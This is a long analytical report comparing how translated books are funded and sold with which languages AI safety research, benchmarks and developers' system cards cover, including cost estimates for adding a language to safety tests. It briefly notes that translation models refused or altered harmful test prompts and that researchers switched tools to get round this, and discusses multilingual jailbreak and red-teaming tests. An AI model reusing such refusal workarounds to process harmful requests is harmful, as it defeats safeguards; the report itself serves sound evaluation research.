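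Even in Germany, which translates a great deal, a few languages supply most of the translated books. According to figures collected in *Who Chooses Literature for Translation?* (Rude-Porubská, 2010), English was the source of 67% of translations into German in 2008, up from 57% in 2004, and French was the source of another 11%. Polish, Hungarian, Chinese and Arabic each supplied less than 1%. Titles from languages outside the top twenty fell from 670 to 149 between 2004 and 2008. The drop is so steep that a change in how the trade counted these titles may explain part of it.

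Publishers in smaller countries often compete for the same few books. Vimr interviewed 47 publishers and editors in the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia and Sweden, and found that competing publishers receive the same pitches at the same time. They may have to bid for a likely international bestseller within days, sometimes before the author has written it. One Norwegian publisher explained that a large house has to take part in the big auctions so as not to miss the next success. A small language can therefore have many translations per head, yet most of them may come from a short list of titles that other countries are also buying.

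Ginsburgh and colleagues base their case against English dominance partly on a ranking of source languages. When they gave each language its own coefficient, Norwegian came first with 1.40, followed by Danish, Swedish and French, and English was fifth with 1.09. This ranking is fragile because each coefficient is in effect a language's overall advantage divided by the logarithm of its number of speakers, which changes with the unit used to count them. The published values make sense only if the unit was a million speakers. If speakers were counted in thousands, the same data would give English a coefficient about twice as high as Norwegian's. The number of translations per 1,000 speakers is a safer measure. English has 0.95, a little more than French and much less than Danish.

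Vimr objects to Heilbron on other grounds, arguing that a single world ranking hides how much countries differ. In 1992 Anatolij Šajkevič used the *Index* to compare the mix of source languages in each country from 1960 to 1983. The five Scandinavian countries formed one cluster, with many translations from English and from each other's languages. The Soviet Union, its satellites and Yugoslavia formed another, with many translations from Russian and few from English. A third group was close to the world average.

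The Soviet cluster reflects politics more than markets. Vimr gives the example of Martin Andersen Nexø, a Danish novelist and communist who moved to East Germany in 1951. German translations of his books came out in East Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but no West German publisher issued one for more than two decades. Neither cost nor audience can explain this gap, since a translation into German costs the same in all four countries and West Germany had the most readers of German.

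### What a translation sells

The *Index* records titles, not copies sold, so it cannot show whether the books covered their costs. Trade estimates provide some sales figures for the United States. University of Rochester's *LitKicks Summarizes the Book Business* estimates that a literary translation usually sells 1,200 to 1,800 copies, though sales of 400 or fewer are not uncommon. According to the 2008 University of Rochester talk, publishers who sell 4,000 to 5,000 copies think they have done an excellent job.

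According to the first of these accounts, a translation costs its publisher about $35,000, including salaries, design, marketing and overheads, and 1,500 copies of a $24 hardcover bring in about $18,000. The publisher loses $17,000 and would have needed to sell roughly 2,900 copies to break even. The talk mentions a similar loss, $15,000 to $20,000, at large houses. These are estimates from people who publish translations and raise money for them, and they are almost two decades old. According to the same blog post, publishers habitually exaggerate sales about fourfold, which is a reason to trust its low figures over sales claims on book jackets.

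If the estimates are even roughly right, most American literary translations are published despite an expected loss. That fits PEN America's report that independent and nonprofit presses published 86% of translations in a 2019 count, although the five largest publishers control over 80% of the American book market. Translations made up only 2.4% of the *New York Times* fiction bestseller lists from 1931 to 2020. Britain is a partial exception, since a 2016 study for the International Booker Prize found that translated fiction sold better on average than fiction written in English. That average is probably high largely because a few authors sell very well and because translated books have usually already succeeded at home.

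### Grants and what they change

Foreign governments often cover the losses. Most translation grants come from the book's country of origin. A British publisher that wants to publish a Croatian novel in translation buys the rights, hires a translator and sends both contracts to Croatia's culture ministry with a cost estimate. If the ministry approves the application, it covers some or all of the translator's fee. It pays 80% of this grant within 30 days of signing an agreement and the rest after receiving a financial report and five copies of the book.

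EUNIC London's *Translation and Publishing Grants* (2026), a guide from the European Union's cultural institutes in London, lists the grant schemes of 30 countries and regions. The schemes vary a great deal in how much funding they offer.

| Country | What the grant covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Romania (main scheme) | translation up to €12,000, some production costs | €15,000 |
| Netherlands | publication in translation | €10,000 |
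| Slovenia | translation, with up to €3,000 more for printing | €10,000 |
| Cyprus | translation, at up to €25 per 250-word page | €7,500 |
| Latvia | rights and printing only | €2,000 |
| Germany (Goethe-Institut) | 40% to 60% of translation costs | none given |
| Poland | up to all translation, rights and printing costs | none given |

The Cypriot limit equals 10 cents a word for a book of 75,000 words, about the length of an ordinary novel. Grants of this size would cover most or all of the translator's fee but not the overheads. A grant of €10,000 would cover only part of a loss like the $17,000 in the American example.

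Readers of a small language benefit from this system only if the country of origin wants its books read in that language. Schemes that fund translations into a small language are rarer. Malta budgets €20,000 a year for translations into Maltese, enough for four grants at the maximum of €5,000 per recipient, and €45,000 for translations out of Maltese. Finland also pays its own publishers to translate books into Finnish. Such schemes are the closest parallel in publishing to a government that funds a safety dataset in its own language.

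Whether grants change which books are translated is harder to establish. Rude-Porubská studied two German schemes that are unusual because they fund translations into the country's own language. One supports literature from Africa, Asia and Latin America, the other literature from central and eastern Europe, and together they can cover up to 90% of a translation's cost. From 1998 to 2008 they funded about 45 titles a year, or 0.67% of all translations published in Germany. They funded a much larger share of literary translations from particular languages, with 11.6% from Russian, 14.1% from Polish and 17.4% from Hungarian. In 1999, when Hungary was guest of honour at the Frankfurt Book Fair, they funded more than 85% of literary translations from Hungarian.

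Rude-Porubská concludes that such schemes do little to change the hierarchy of languages. In the scheme for Africa, Asia and Latin America, for example, 68% of the titles were translated from Spanish, English, French or Portuguese. The committees also choose only among books that a publisher has already picked. These findings don't show how many of the funded books would have come out without the money. Translations from the guest country rose sharply along with the grants around the book fair, which suggests that the grants helped, but publicity also rose, and publishers had a commercial reason to bring out Hungarian novels that autumn.

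Norway shows why a cleaner test is difficult. NORLA, the agency that promotes Norwegian literature abroad, approved 510 of 521 applications in 2022, supporting translations into 46 languages. That leaves almost no unfunded books to compare with the funded ones. *Norway Funded 529 Translations in One Year* (Northern Voices) reports a total of about €850,000 for 2024, or some €1,600 per grant. That would not pay for the translation of a novel, so a grant can make the difference only for books that were already nearly viable. It also reports that Lithuania has funded about 650 translations in 25 years on roughly €100,000 a year. If the whole budget went on grants, the average grant was more than twice the size of Norway's. Norway's lead is therefore probably due more to foreign publishers' interest in Scandinavian crime fiction than to the size of its grants.

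Funders might be expected to correct the hierarchy among languages, but they also have reasons to follow it. In *A Small, Stateless Nation in the World Market for Book Translations*, McMartin identifies two strategies in the Flemish Literature Fund's grants, one of which is to focus on central languages such as English. This makes sense for Flanders because an English edition can lead to editions in other languages, but it means that even subsidised books may reach readers of peripheral languages late.

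### Machine translation since 2025

A sudden fall in the cost of translation comes closer to the test that the UNESCO data could not provide. In November 2025 Amazon introduced Kindle Translate, which uses AI to translate e-books by authors who publish through its self-publishing service. According to Amazon (2025), in an announcement updated in June 2026, the service is free and thousands of authors have used it. A human translator would have charged them thousands of dollars. A translation takes up to 24 hours, according to Amazon's *Getting Started with Kindle Translate*, and by default it goes on sale at the same price as the original.

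Small languages have not been added quickly, as they should have been if that fee were the only obstacle. At launch, the trade site PPC Land reported, the service translated between English and Spanish in both directions and from German into English. Amazon's *Kindle Translate Languages* shows that French was added next, with all three languages then translated both to and from English. Italian and Portuguese had followed by the end of June 2026. In December 2026 the service was still open by invitation only and limited to these six languages. It did not include Danish, Norwegian or Icelandic, whose readers get many translations from ordinary publishers, or Bengali, which has more than three times as many native speakers as Italian.

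The order in which Amazon added languages fits the idea that the number of paying customers matters more than the number of speakers, but the six languages have more in common than their speakers' income. They are all European and fairly similar, and Amazon specifically excludes books in Japanese, although Japan is a rich country with a large book market. Japanese may be harder to translate well, or Amazon may have had trouble extending the service to its separate Japanese site. Amazon has not explained its choices, and a year is a short time to judge a product still in testing.

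With cheap translation, the fixed cost is per language rather than per book. Amazon has to build and check a system for each language it adds, and it withholds translations that fail its automated quality tests. Once the system is in place, translating another title costs almost nothing. Authors can choose to have their books published automatically in each new language Amazon adds. A language that Amazon adds could therefore gain thousands of titles within weeks, but one it leaves out gains none, even if a particular book might have sold well in it.

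## Which languages AI safety research and developers' reports cover

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety work by language comparable to UNESCO's bibliography of translated books. Finding out which languages are covered means combining surveys of research papers, reviews of published tests and companies' reports on their own models. English comes first in all of these sources, but the languages that follow differ from one source to another.

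### English and everything else

The survey of conference papers by Yong and colleagues gives the broadest picture of the research. They sorted a little over 200 relevant papers into those on English alone, those on one other language and those on two or more. In 2020 the English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5, and in 2024 by 83. English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. The labels seem reliable, because when four pairs of annotators each labelled a separate set of 20 papers, the lists of languages within pairs were almost identical (0.96, where 1 is a perfect match).

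A gap measured in papers widens as the field grows, even if English-only papers keep the same share. If 70% of papers were English-only every year, they would outnumber the rest by 4 in a year with 10 papers and by 40 in a year with 100. The increase from 5 to 83 therefore doesn't establish on its own that the growth was disproportionately English, which is how Yong and colleagues describe it. The ten-to-one ratio is better evidence of how far English dominates.

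The choice of papers could bias the ratio in either direction. Yong and colleagues chose computational linguistics conferences because they expected more languages there than at general machine learning conferences, so the field as a whole may focus even more on English. But their keyword search may have missed studies of hate speech in Arabic or Hindi whose abstracts never mention safety. Neither bias seems large enough to reverse a ten-to-one ratio.

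When researchers do study other languages, they tend to study many at once. Afrikaans appears in a single paper, which covers about 30 languages. Swahili and Telugu also appear mostly in large multilingual studies. Studies of one smaller language, such as a paper on offensive language in Nepali social media, are rare. One possible reason, based on the break-even model, is that a team that has already written its prompts and built its scoring system can add a language for the price of translating and checking, whereas a team working only on Telugu has to pay for the prompts and scoring system as well.

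Yong and colleagues suggest another reason: reviewers may prefer multilingual papers to papers on a single non-English language. This is a guess, because they could not see rejected papers. But they did find that papers on a single non-English language were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop, which is usually less prestigious than the main conference. If reviewers do have this preference, a Telugu study costs its authors more and brings them less recognition.

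Chinese is the hardest case to explain by cost. It has more native speakers than English, a great deal of online text and a large research community, so a Chinese safety test cannot be close to ten times as expensive as an English one. University researchers have no paying users. They benefit when other researchers, most of whom study English, read and reuse their work. The break-even rule can account for this if a safety test's audience is measured by the number of researchers who would use it. But the rule then predicts that English will dominate because it already does, and that explanation is hard to distinguish from habit.

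English-only papers outnumber the others on every safety topic in the survey. The imbalance is greatest for alignment (training models to behave as intended) and jailbreaking (using specially written prompts to get around a model's refusal training). Very few multilingual papers cover privacy or policy, although privacy law differs from country to country.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% do not name the language they studied, while every paper on another language does. Yong and colleagues had to infer the language of those English-only papers from their datasets. They point out that the submission system already lets authors list the languages they studied but keeps the answers private. Publishing those answers would make the next survey much easier.

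### Which languages have their own tests

*Benchmarks* are standard tests that any developer can run, so they give others something to use, which a paper that studies a language may not. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 concern safety and 10 concern capability, meaning what a model knows and can do. They found that 24 of the 37 include at least one low-resource language and that 16 focus on such languages, namely 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks and 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks.

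This contrast is weak evidence about capability testing in general. Mustafa and Wu included the ten capability benchmarks as examples of method, and most come from projects devoted to African, Indian or Latin American languages. A random sample would contain far more English. The figure of 7 in 27 is more informative because they searched broadly for multilingual and non-English safety tests. Two of the 27 are English-only benchmarks that they kept for comparison, and without them the share is 7 in 25, or 28%.

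Researchers have built large capability benchmarks in languages with little text, such as AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset that Mustafa and Wu count as a safety benchmark, covers 15. Members of the Masakhane research network built both AfriHate and AfriQA, a capability benchmark, so the annotators and institutions needed for a safety test already exist for at least some African languages. A safety test may still cost more than a capability test, because recognising a harmful reply takes judgement, while a knowledge question has a right answer.

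Mustafa and Wu also rated the quality of each benchmark, scoring it 0, 1 or 2 on nine aspects such as native-written data and local categories of harm. Mustafa rated all 37, and Wu independently rated 12 of them. Their ratings matched 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.43. They settled their 48 disagreements by rechecking the sources, and changed 18 of the original ratings. The kappa applies to these quality ratings, not to the count of 7 in 27. Deciding whether a benchmark "focuses" on low-resource languages also takes some judgement, though probably less.

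By these ratings, the benchmarks are weakest on dialects and on mixing languages within a sentence, with an average of 0.44 out of 2. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for either. The two raters agreed poorly on this aspect at first (a kappa of 0.21), so the average is rough, but the problem is clear. AraSafe, for example, has 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the speakers came from Egypt, and spoken Arabic varies a great deal between countries.

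A project can also list many languages but do little work in each. The guardrail model DuoGuard was tested in only four languages, all high-resource, although the model it builds on supports 29. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but 77% of its 1.91 million training examples are machine translations from English. LinguaSafe, a benchmark, initially found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Rewriting and human correction reduced those rates to 12% and 3%. Without that stage, a benchmark could claim to cover Bengali while testing models with garbled questions.

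Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian have the most native-written safety material in the review. Mustafa and Wu found very little for the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, or for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Coverage does not simply follow income, since Bengali speakers are mostly poorer than the speakers of many languages that have no safety benchmark of their own in the review.

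### African languages

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, looked specifically for work on low-resource languages, with particular attention to Africa. Their searches of three academic databases returned about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and an automatic filter by date and keyword cut these to 242. They then used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to screen each paper against their criteria, which left 70. They checked the rejected papers and found none they needed. They kept 50 for the review.

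They conclude that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions, and name three. LSR tests whether models still refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. UbuntuGuard, which they call the first African safety benchmark based on written policies, tests models against rules suited to African settings. Uhura mainly tests truthfulness and scientific knowledge, so it is a safety benchmark only in a broad sense.

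The number of benchmarks only weakly supports that conclusion. Lemofouet and colleagues give two examples built for South Asia, IndicSafe and IndicJR, and three for Africa. South Asia is still better served, because IndicJR alone covers 12 languages, general multilingual benchmarks often include Hindi or Bengali, and Africa has far more languages to cover. Counting the languages or speakers covered would show the difference better than counting datasets.

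The count also depends on what qualifies as a safety benchmark. AfriHate is not among the three, perhaps because it tests hate speech detection rather than a chatbot's answers. Adding its 15 languages would change the result considerably. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only studies written in English, so they may have missed work published locally, for instance in French.

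LSR does not fit a strict version of the cost explanation well. Godwin Faruna is its sole author, and Igala is a small language even within Nigeria. A single researcher who cares about a language must therefore be able to afford to produce a basic safety test, though the cost may deter companies that see no return from it. Coverage that starts this way depends on who happens to be interested, and it may remain a single small test for years.

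### What developers report testing

Researchers can publish a test in Igala, but a commercial model gets safer only if its developer acts on the results. Yong and colleagues looked at the highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and found 24 with a technical report. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only 5. Yong and colleagues credit Meta, Cohere and OpenAI, among others, with such work. These figures date from May 2025.

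Yong and colleagues also observe that developers red-team a model mostly in the languages they used to train it to follow instructions. A language that the model learned only in pretraining is therefore likely to be missing from the safety tests too.

Anthropic publishes enough detail to compare its safety and capability tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the tests the company ran before releasing these two versions of the same model. It describes the languages used in four sets of tests.

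| Test | What it measures | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Share of replies that do not help with the harm | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian |
| Single harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Over-refusal | The same seven |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge in many school and university subjects | 42, including French, German, Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa |
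| MILU | Knowledge, including of Indian culture | English, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu |

The capability tests thus cover at least six times as many languages as the safety tests. The capability tests include Bengali, Yoruba and Igbo, which the safety tests do not. Fable 5.1 answered an average of 94.0% of the questions correctly across the 42 languages, and 93.0% across the 11 in MILU. These averages suggest that the model is useful in many languages for which Anthropic gives no results from its standard safety tests. The figure of seven languages applies only to tests of single requests. Anthropic also runs longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually works towards something harmful, but it does not mention languages in its description of those tests.

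The list of seven seems to have been stable for some time. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same seven and describes the tests as matching those for two previous models, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 included an evaluation of multilingual performance for the first time, comparing accuracy in English with accuracy in several low-resource languages. Anthropic therefore extended its published capability tests to these languages without extending its standard safety tests in the same way.

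In the October summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes three models that followed the September card: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The company may have added languages for any of them. The summary of Haiku 5.5's election test gives the number of requests (600, half of them harmful) but not their language. The English-only papers that Yong and colleagues read often omit the language too.

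Fixed costs could explain much of the difference between 7 and 42 languages. Global MMLU and MILU are public datasets with answer keys, so others have already paid for the questions, and a computer can mark the replies. To add Bengali to its safety test, Anthropic would need prompts for all 16 areas of its usage policy that the test covers, and a reliable way to judge the replies. But several public safety benchmarks already include Bengali, so a lack of prompts cannot be the whole reason. Anthropic may not want to rely on public prompts, which can end up in a model's training data, or may doubt that testing another language would reveal anything new.

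The outside summary mentions minimal differences among the seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview, and the doubt would be reasonable if that held for other languages too. But all seven are major languages, so their similar results are little evidence about Yoruba. In the September card, Anthropic reports one overall rate for all seven, so readers can't see even those differences. Yong and colleagues warn against such averages, citing a model called Vicuna whose respectable average hid a very poor result in Bengali.

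Anthropic does not explain its choice of languages when it describes the tests. The seven languages use six writing systems, with only English and French sharing one. This suggests that Anthropic may have wanted a varied sample to catch failures of cross-lingual transfer, rather than simply choosing the languages of its largest markets. Spanish has far more native speakers than French, Korean or Russian, but it would not have added a writing system.

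### Speakers, income and web text compared

The first prediction of the cost explanation was that coverage would follow the number of paying users more closely than the number of speakers. Developers rarely publish user numbers by language, so a rough test has to use speakers' incomes instead. The table below compares eight languages by number of native speakers (in round figures), income per person and share of Common Crawl (both in broad bands).

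It also shows three measures of coverage: the number of safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review that cover only that language, whether the language is in XSafety, and whether it is in Anthropic's safety tests. Lemofouet and colleagues describe XSafety as a benchmark with 28,000 examples in ten languages.

| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Income | Web text | Own benchmarks | XSafety | Anthropic |
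|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin Chinese | over 900 | middle | over 1% | 2 | yes | yes |
| Spanish | nearly 500 | middle | over 1% | 0 | yes | no |
| Hindi | about 350 | lower | under 1% | 0 | yes | yes |
| Arabic | over 300 | mixed | under 1% | 1 | yes | yes |
| Bengali | 230 | lower | under 1% | 2 | yes | no |
| Japanese | about 125 | high | over 1% | 0 | yes | no |
| Korean | about 80 | high | under 1% | 0 | no | yes |
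| Polish | about 40 | high | over 1% | 1 | no | no |

Coverage is most closely related to the number of speakers, though the relationship is loose. XSafety includes the six languages with the most speakers and leaves out the other two. Chinese and Arabic have coverage on all three measures, and Hindi and Bengali on two. Spanish is the main exception because it has nearly 500 million speakers but is covered only in XSafety.

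Income is a worse predictor of coverage. Japanese, Korean and Polish, the three languages with the richest speakers, are each covered on only one measure. Income multiplied by the number of speakers also predicts coverage poorly. Japan's economy is several times larger than those of Bangladesh and West Bengal combined, yet Bengali has more coverage than Japanese. Neither number of speakers nor income explains Anthropic's choices, since it tests Korean but not Japanese, and Hindi but not Spanish.

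This seems to count against the first prediction, but that prediction applies best to companies, and only the last column records the decisions of a company with customers. The benchmarks in the other two columns come mostly from researchers, who have their own reasons to choose Bengali. A paper about failures of safety training is more interesting if it covers languages where failure is likely. Mustafa and Wu also warn that they relied mainly on English-language venues, so they could easily have missed Japanese or Korean benchmarks published at home. Adding a few would change the ranking.

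A shortage of text explains the coverage of these eight languages no better than income does. Spanish, Japanese and Polish have plenty of web text but little coverage, while Hindi, Arabic and Bengali have less text and more coverage. Scarce text may still make a test more expensive or its translations worse, but it has not prevented researchers from building tests. The shortage could matter more for languages such as Igala, which have much less text than any language in the table.

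Eight languages are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of scarce data or researchers' habits, and a different choice of eight could change the result. French, for instance, is in both XSafety and Anthropic's list, and replacing Polish with French would make income look like a somewhat better predictor of coverage. Comparing the languages a developer tests with its number of users in each language would be a far better way to tell whether companies test the languages their customers use.

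## What it costs to add one language to a safety evaluation

Anthropic's standard safety tests leave out Bengali and Yoruba, although its knowledge tests include both. Cost can explain this omission only if adding a language is expensive. Developers rarely publish what they pay for this work, but several research teams report their rates, and one also reports how long the work took. These figures are enough to roughly estimate the price of each step: translating English prompts by machine, correcting and adapting them, scoring the models' answers, checking the LLM judge, and repeating the scoring for each new model.

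### Machine translation

Machine translation costs very little. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Polish. About three quarters of the 2,113 items are safety prompts or real chatbot conversations, and the rest are mathematics problems. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and projected a total cost of about $97, or about $9 per language. GPT-5.1 would have cost $145. In a trial, all of its translations passed the format checks, compared with 97% of GPT-5-mini's. The cheapest model would have cost $5, but 16% of its translations failed the checks.

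The $97 figure is a projection, at list prices, from 14 items translated into Thai, and it excludes repairs. In two of the seven collections, 978 of 6,820 translations failed, and Al Sahili and colleagues had to redo them, some more than once. They used GPT-4o for the first round of repairs, and at its average price, redoing all 978 five times would cost about $32. The cost may be higher because some items were long conversations, but it would still be small.

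A safety test consists largely of harmful requests, which a language model may refuse to translate, and these refusals are a bigger nuisance than the price. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for seven African languages, used Google Translate for six of them. For Yoruba it used a smaller open model for African languages, because Google Translate does not reliably preserve Yoruba's accent marks and commercial language models often refused the prompts. Mustafa and Wu describe a similar case, in which the benchmark SafetyBench switched to Baidu's translation service because ChatGPT refused some unsafe texts and altered others. The $97 does not include the time researchers spend working around such refusals.

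### Correction by native speakers

Akinode and colleagues hired native speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website, to correct the machine translations at $0.50 per prompt. Most of their languages have 986 prompts, but 343 of these mix the language with English, and for those they paid one annotator $0.40 per prompt. Two translators shared the remaining 643, correcting 350 and 343 with an overlap of 50 so that the team could compare their work. The team therefore paid for 693 corrections at $0.50 and 343 mixed-language prompts at $0.40, or about $484 per language.

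The hourly pay was low, at roughly $3.40 to $4.90. A correction took 4 to 6 minutes, or 7 to 10 if the translator also adapted the prompt to local conditions, so the 693 corrections would have taken roughly 70 to 100 hours. Akinode and colleagues say the rates matched what the annotators had quoted.

Other teams paid far more. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) paid 50 annotators $18 an hour to work on seven Southeast Asian languages for *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals working on RTP-LX, a benchmark for toxic language, earned $19 to $54 an hour across 28 languages. At RTP-LX's rates, the 693 African corrections would have cost between $1,300 and $5,500 per language instead of $347. A team's budget therefore depends much more on whom it hires than on which translation model it uses.

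Even skilled annotators have a reason to start from a machine translation. Tasawong and colleagues found that people produce different versions when they translate the same sentence from scratch, but end up with nearly the same text when they edit the same machine draft under strict guidelines.

### Cultural adaptation

By the timings above, correcting a prompt and adapting it to local conditions takes about 70% longer than correcting it alone. In the African version, for example, a request for help with cheating in online exams becomes a question about how schools cheat in two named Ugandan exams. For Swahili, translators might replace a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one.

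The work can require knowledge of the law as well as the language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that government AI institutes ran in ten languages. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so complying with the prompt would no longer be illegal. A language spoken in several countries may need several versions of the same test, each with its own cost.

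Adaptation also starts from someone else's list of harms. Islam and colleagues argue that translation can preserve what a prompt is asking for and still miss harms specific to Bengali society. Having native speakers write the prompts instead takes more people. According to Mustafa and Wu, 30 Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, and the African hate speech dataset AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

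### What happens without correction

Correction costs at least a hundred times as much as machine translation, so a team short of money will be tempted to skip it. The benchmark *LinguaSafe* (2025) is the best evidence of what the team would lose by doing so. A language model translated or adapted each prompt, estimated the quality of the result and refined it, and then people made further corrections. Mustafa and Wu report that Bengali errors fell from 71% to 12%. In a test with 699 prompts, the number in the government exercise, the same fall would leave about 84 faulty prompts instead of 496.

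Mistranslated prompts can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the translation garbles a harmful request, the model may deflect, which can be mistaken for safe behavior. If the translation makes the request harmless, the model will rightly answer it, but a judge that compares the answer with the English original, as Al Sahili and colleagues' judge did, may record a failure.

The remaining 12% is still a problem because every language in the government exercise came within about 10 to 15% of its English result. If most of the errors changed a prompt's meaning, they could create or hide a gap of that size. Many are probably too minor to affect the answer, but the error rate alone does not show how many are serious.

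Translation models have improved since *LinguaSafe*, so 71% may be far too high for 2026. A separate language model judged that 99.6% of Al Sahili and colleagues' translations kept the original meaning. They treat this as a screening result because such judges tend to be lenient. They also found 274 items that had passed the format checks but were still in English. Their planned check by bilingual readers covers only 15 items per language and was unfinished when they published.

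A poor choice of translation model can also ruin the data for a whole language. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared two free models on 1,725 prompts. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated 98% of TowerInstruct's Hindi translations as bad, but only 4% of NLLB's. TowerInstruct was not built for Hindi, so a team can avoid this mistake, but only by checking the output.

### Scoring the answers

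The cost of scoring depends on the number of prompts and the number of models tested. In the government exercise, putting the full set of 699 prompts to two models produced 1,398 answers per language. Human annotators reviewed the answers, and their verdict overrode the LLM judge's whenever the two disagreed. Vij and colleagues do not report wages or hours. Assuming two minutes per answer, one annotator would need about 47 hours per language.

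The table shows the cost of a test of this size in one new language. The first column of prices uses what Akinode and colleagues paid, including $0.20 for each answer an annotator labelled. The second uses RTP-LX's hourly rates, with 7 to 10 minutes for each prompt and 2 minutes for each answer.

| Step | At freelance piece rates | At $19 to $54 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of 699 prompts | $3 | $3 |
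| Correction and cultural adaptation | $350 | $1,550 to $6,300 |
| One person scores 1,398 answers | $280 | $890 to $2,500 |
| Total for two models | about $630 | $2,400 to $8,800 |
| Scoring for each further model | $140 | $440 to $1,260 |

Machine translation is by far the cheapest step, at $3, or less than half a percent of the total. Making the translation fit for use is the most expensive. This weakens the prediction that cheaper translation will bring in neglected languages, because machine translation is now such a small part of the cost.

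### Checking the judge

An LLM judge can save most of the scoring cost if people need to check only a sample of its verdicts. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers, or 5% of the total. At two minutes per answer, the sample would take 100 hours and the full set 2,000. Akinode and colleagues had three people label the same 250 answers in each of six languages, which at their rates cost $150 per language.

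How much a team can save depends on how well the judge reads the language. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge agreed closely with human annotators on whether answers were safe, with kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe*, which used four labels instead of two, reports an average kappa of 0.64. Akinode and colleagues measured simple agreement across three labels and found that GPT-4.1 matched the human majority on 80% of Swahili answers but only 57% of Amharic ones. The Amharic answers were hard for people to label too, and in 36 of the 250 cases all three annotators chose different labels.

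The judge cannot replace human readers at 57%, so testing Amharic properly costs more than testing Swahili. This suggests that the fixed cost is higher for some languages, though only partly because of a shortage of text. In the government exercise, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers, compared with 15.0% in Telugu and 5% or less in Swahili and Malay. A common mistake was to accept an answer that gave harmful information after a warning.

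### Repeating the test

A team can reuse its prompts, but it has to collect and score new answers for every model. If people read every answer, the total cost of scoring will match the cost of preparing the prompts by the fifth model at the latest, at the rates in the table. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper behind the XSafety benchmark, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which newer models have since replaced. The provider of Grok-3 and Grok-4 withdrew both while Akinode and colleagues were still testing them, which left gaps in the results.

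The prompts also go out of date when models start doing new things. After testing chatbot answers, the government institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes had to adapt new English material, translate it into eight languages, have native speakers validate it and annotate the results again. They also used two LLM judges instead of one.

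### Who can afford this

A large developer can afford to add a language. Even the highest total in the table is below the $12,000 translator's fee for the novel in the earlier example. If Anthropic added 35 languages to its standard safety tests, to match the number in its knowledge tests, it would pay between $85,000 and $310,000 at the hourly rates in the table. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and even the higher figure is less than 2% of $20 million. A developer might want ten times as many prompts, which could raise the bill to $3 million. A large company could pay that, though someone would have to argue for it.

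Among university groups, Kumar and colleagues cite their budget as the reason people checked only 50 items in each of 16 languages. Three annotators, each paid $12 an hour, checked every item, for a total of 2,400 annotations. If an annotation took three minutes, the whole check cost about $1,440 before any platform fees. Akinode and colleagues paid translators and annotators a total of about $4,150 for all seven African languages, and also relied on research grants and on credits from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

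The cost is therefore often a real obstacle for the people who build the tests, so even an amount that is trivial to OpenAI or Google can determine which languages have a public benchmark.

### Costs outside the budget

A developer could reply that annotators' pay is the smallest expense, and that the main fixed costs are finding and managing qualified people, keeping the test up to date and handling dangerous material securely.

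Qualified people can be hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues left out Laos, Cambodia, Brunei and East Timor because they found no annotators there who met their requirements. Khmer, Cambodia's main language, has more than 15 million speakers, so the shortage was of skilled people the team could reach. Higher pay might have attracted some. Akinode and colleagues likewise included only languages for which they could recruit reliable annotators and check their work.

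This does not explain why Yoruba or Bengali is left out. Akinode and colleagues found six people for Yoruba through an ordinary freelance website. For Bengali, Islam and colleagues list recent research on mathematical reasoning, dialect speech and sign language, and conclude that the language lacks safety coverage rather than research in general.

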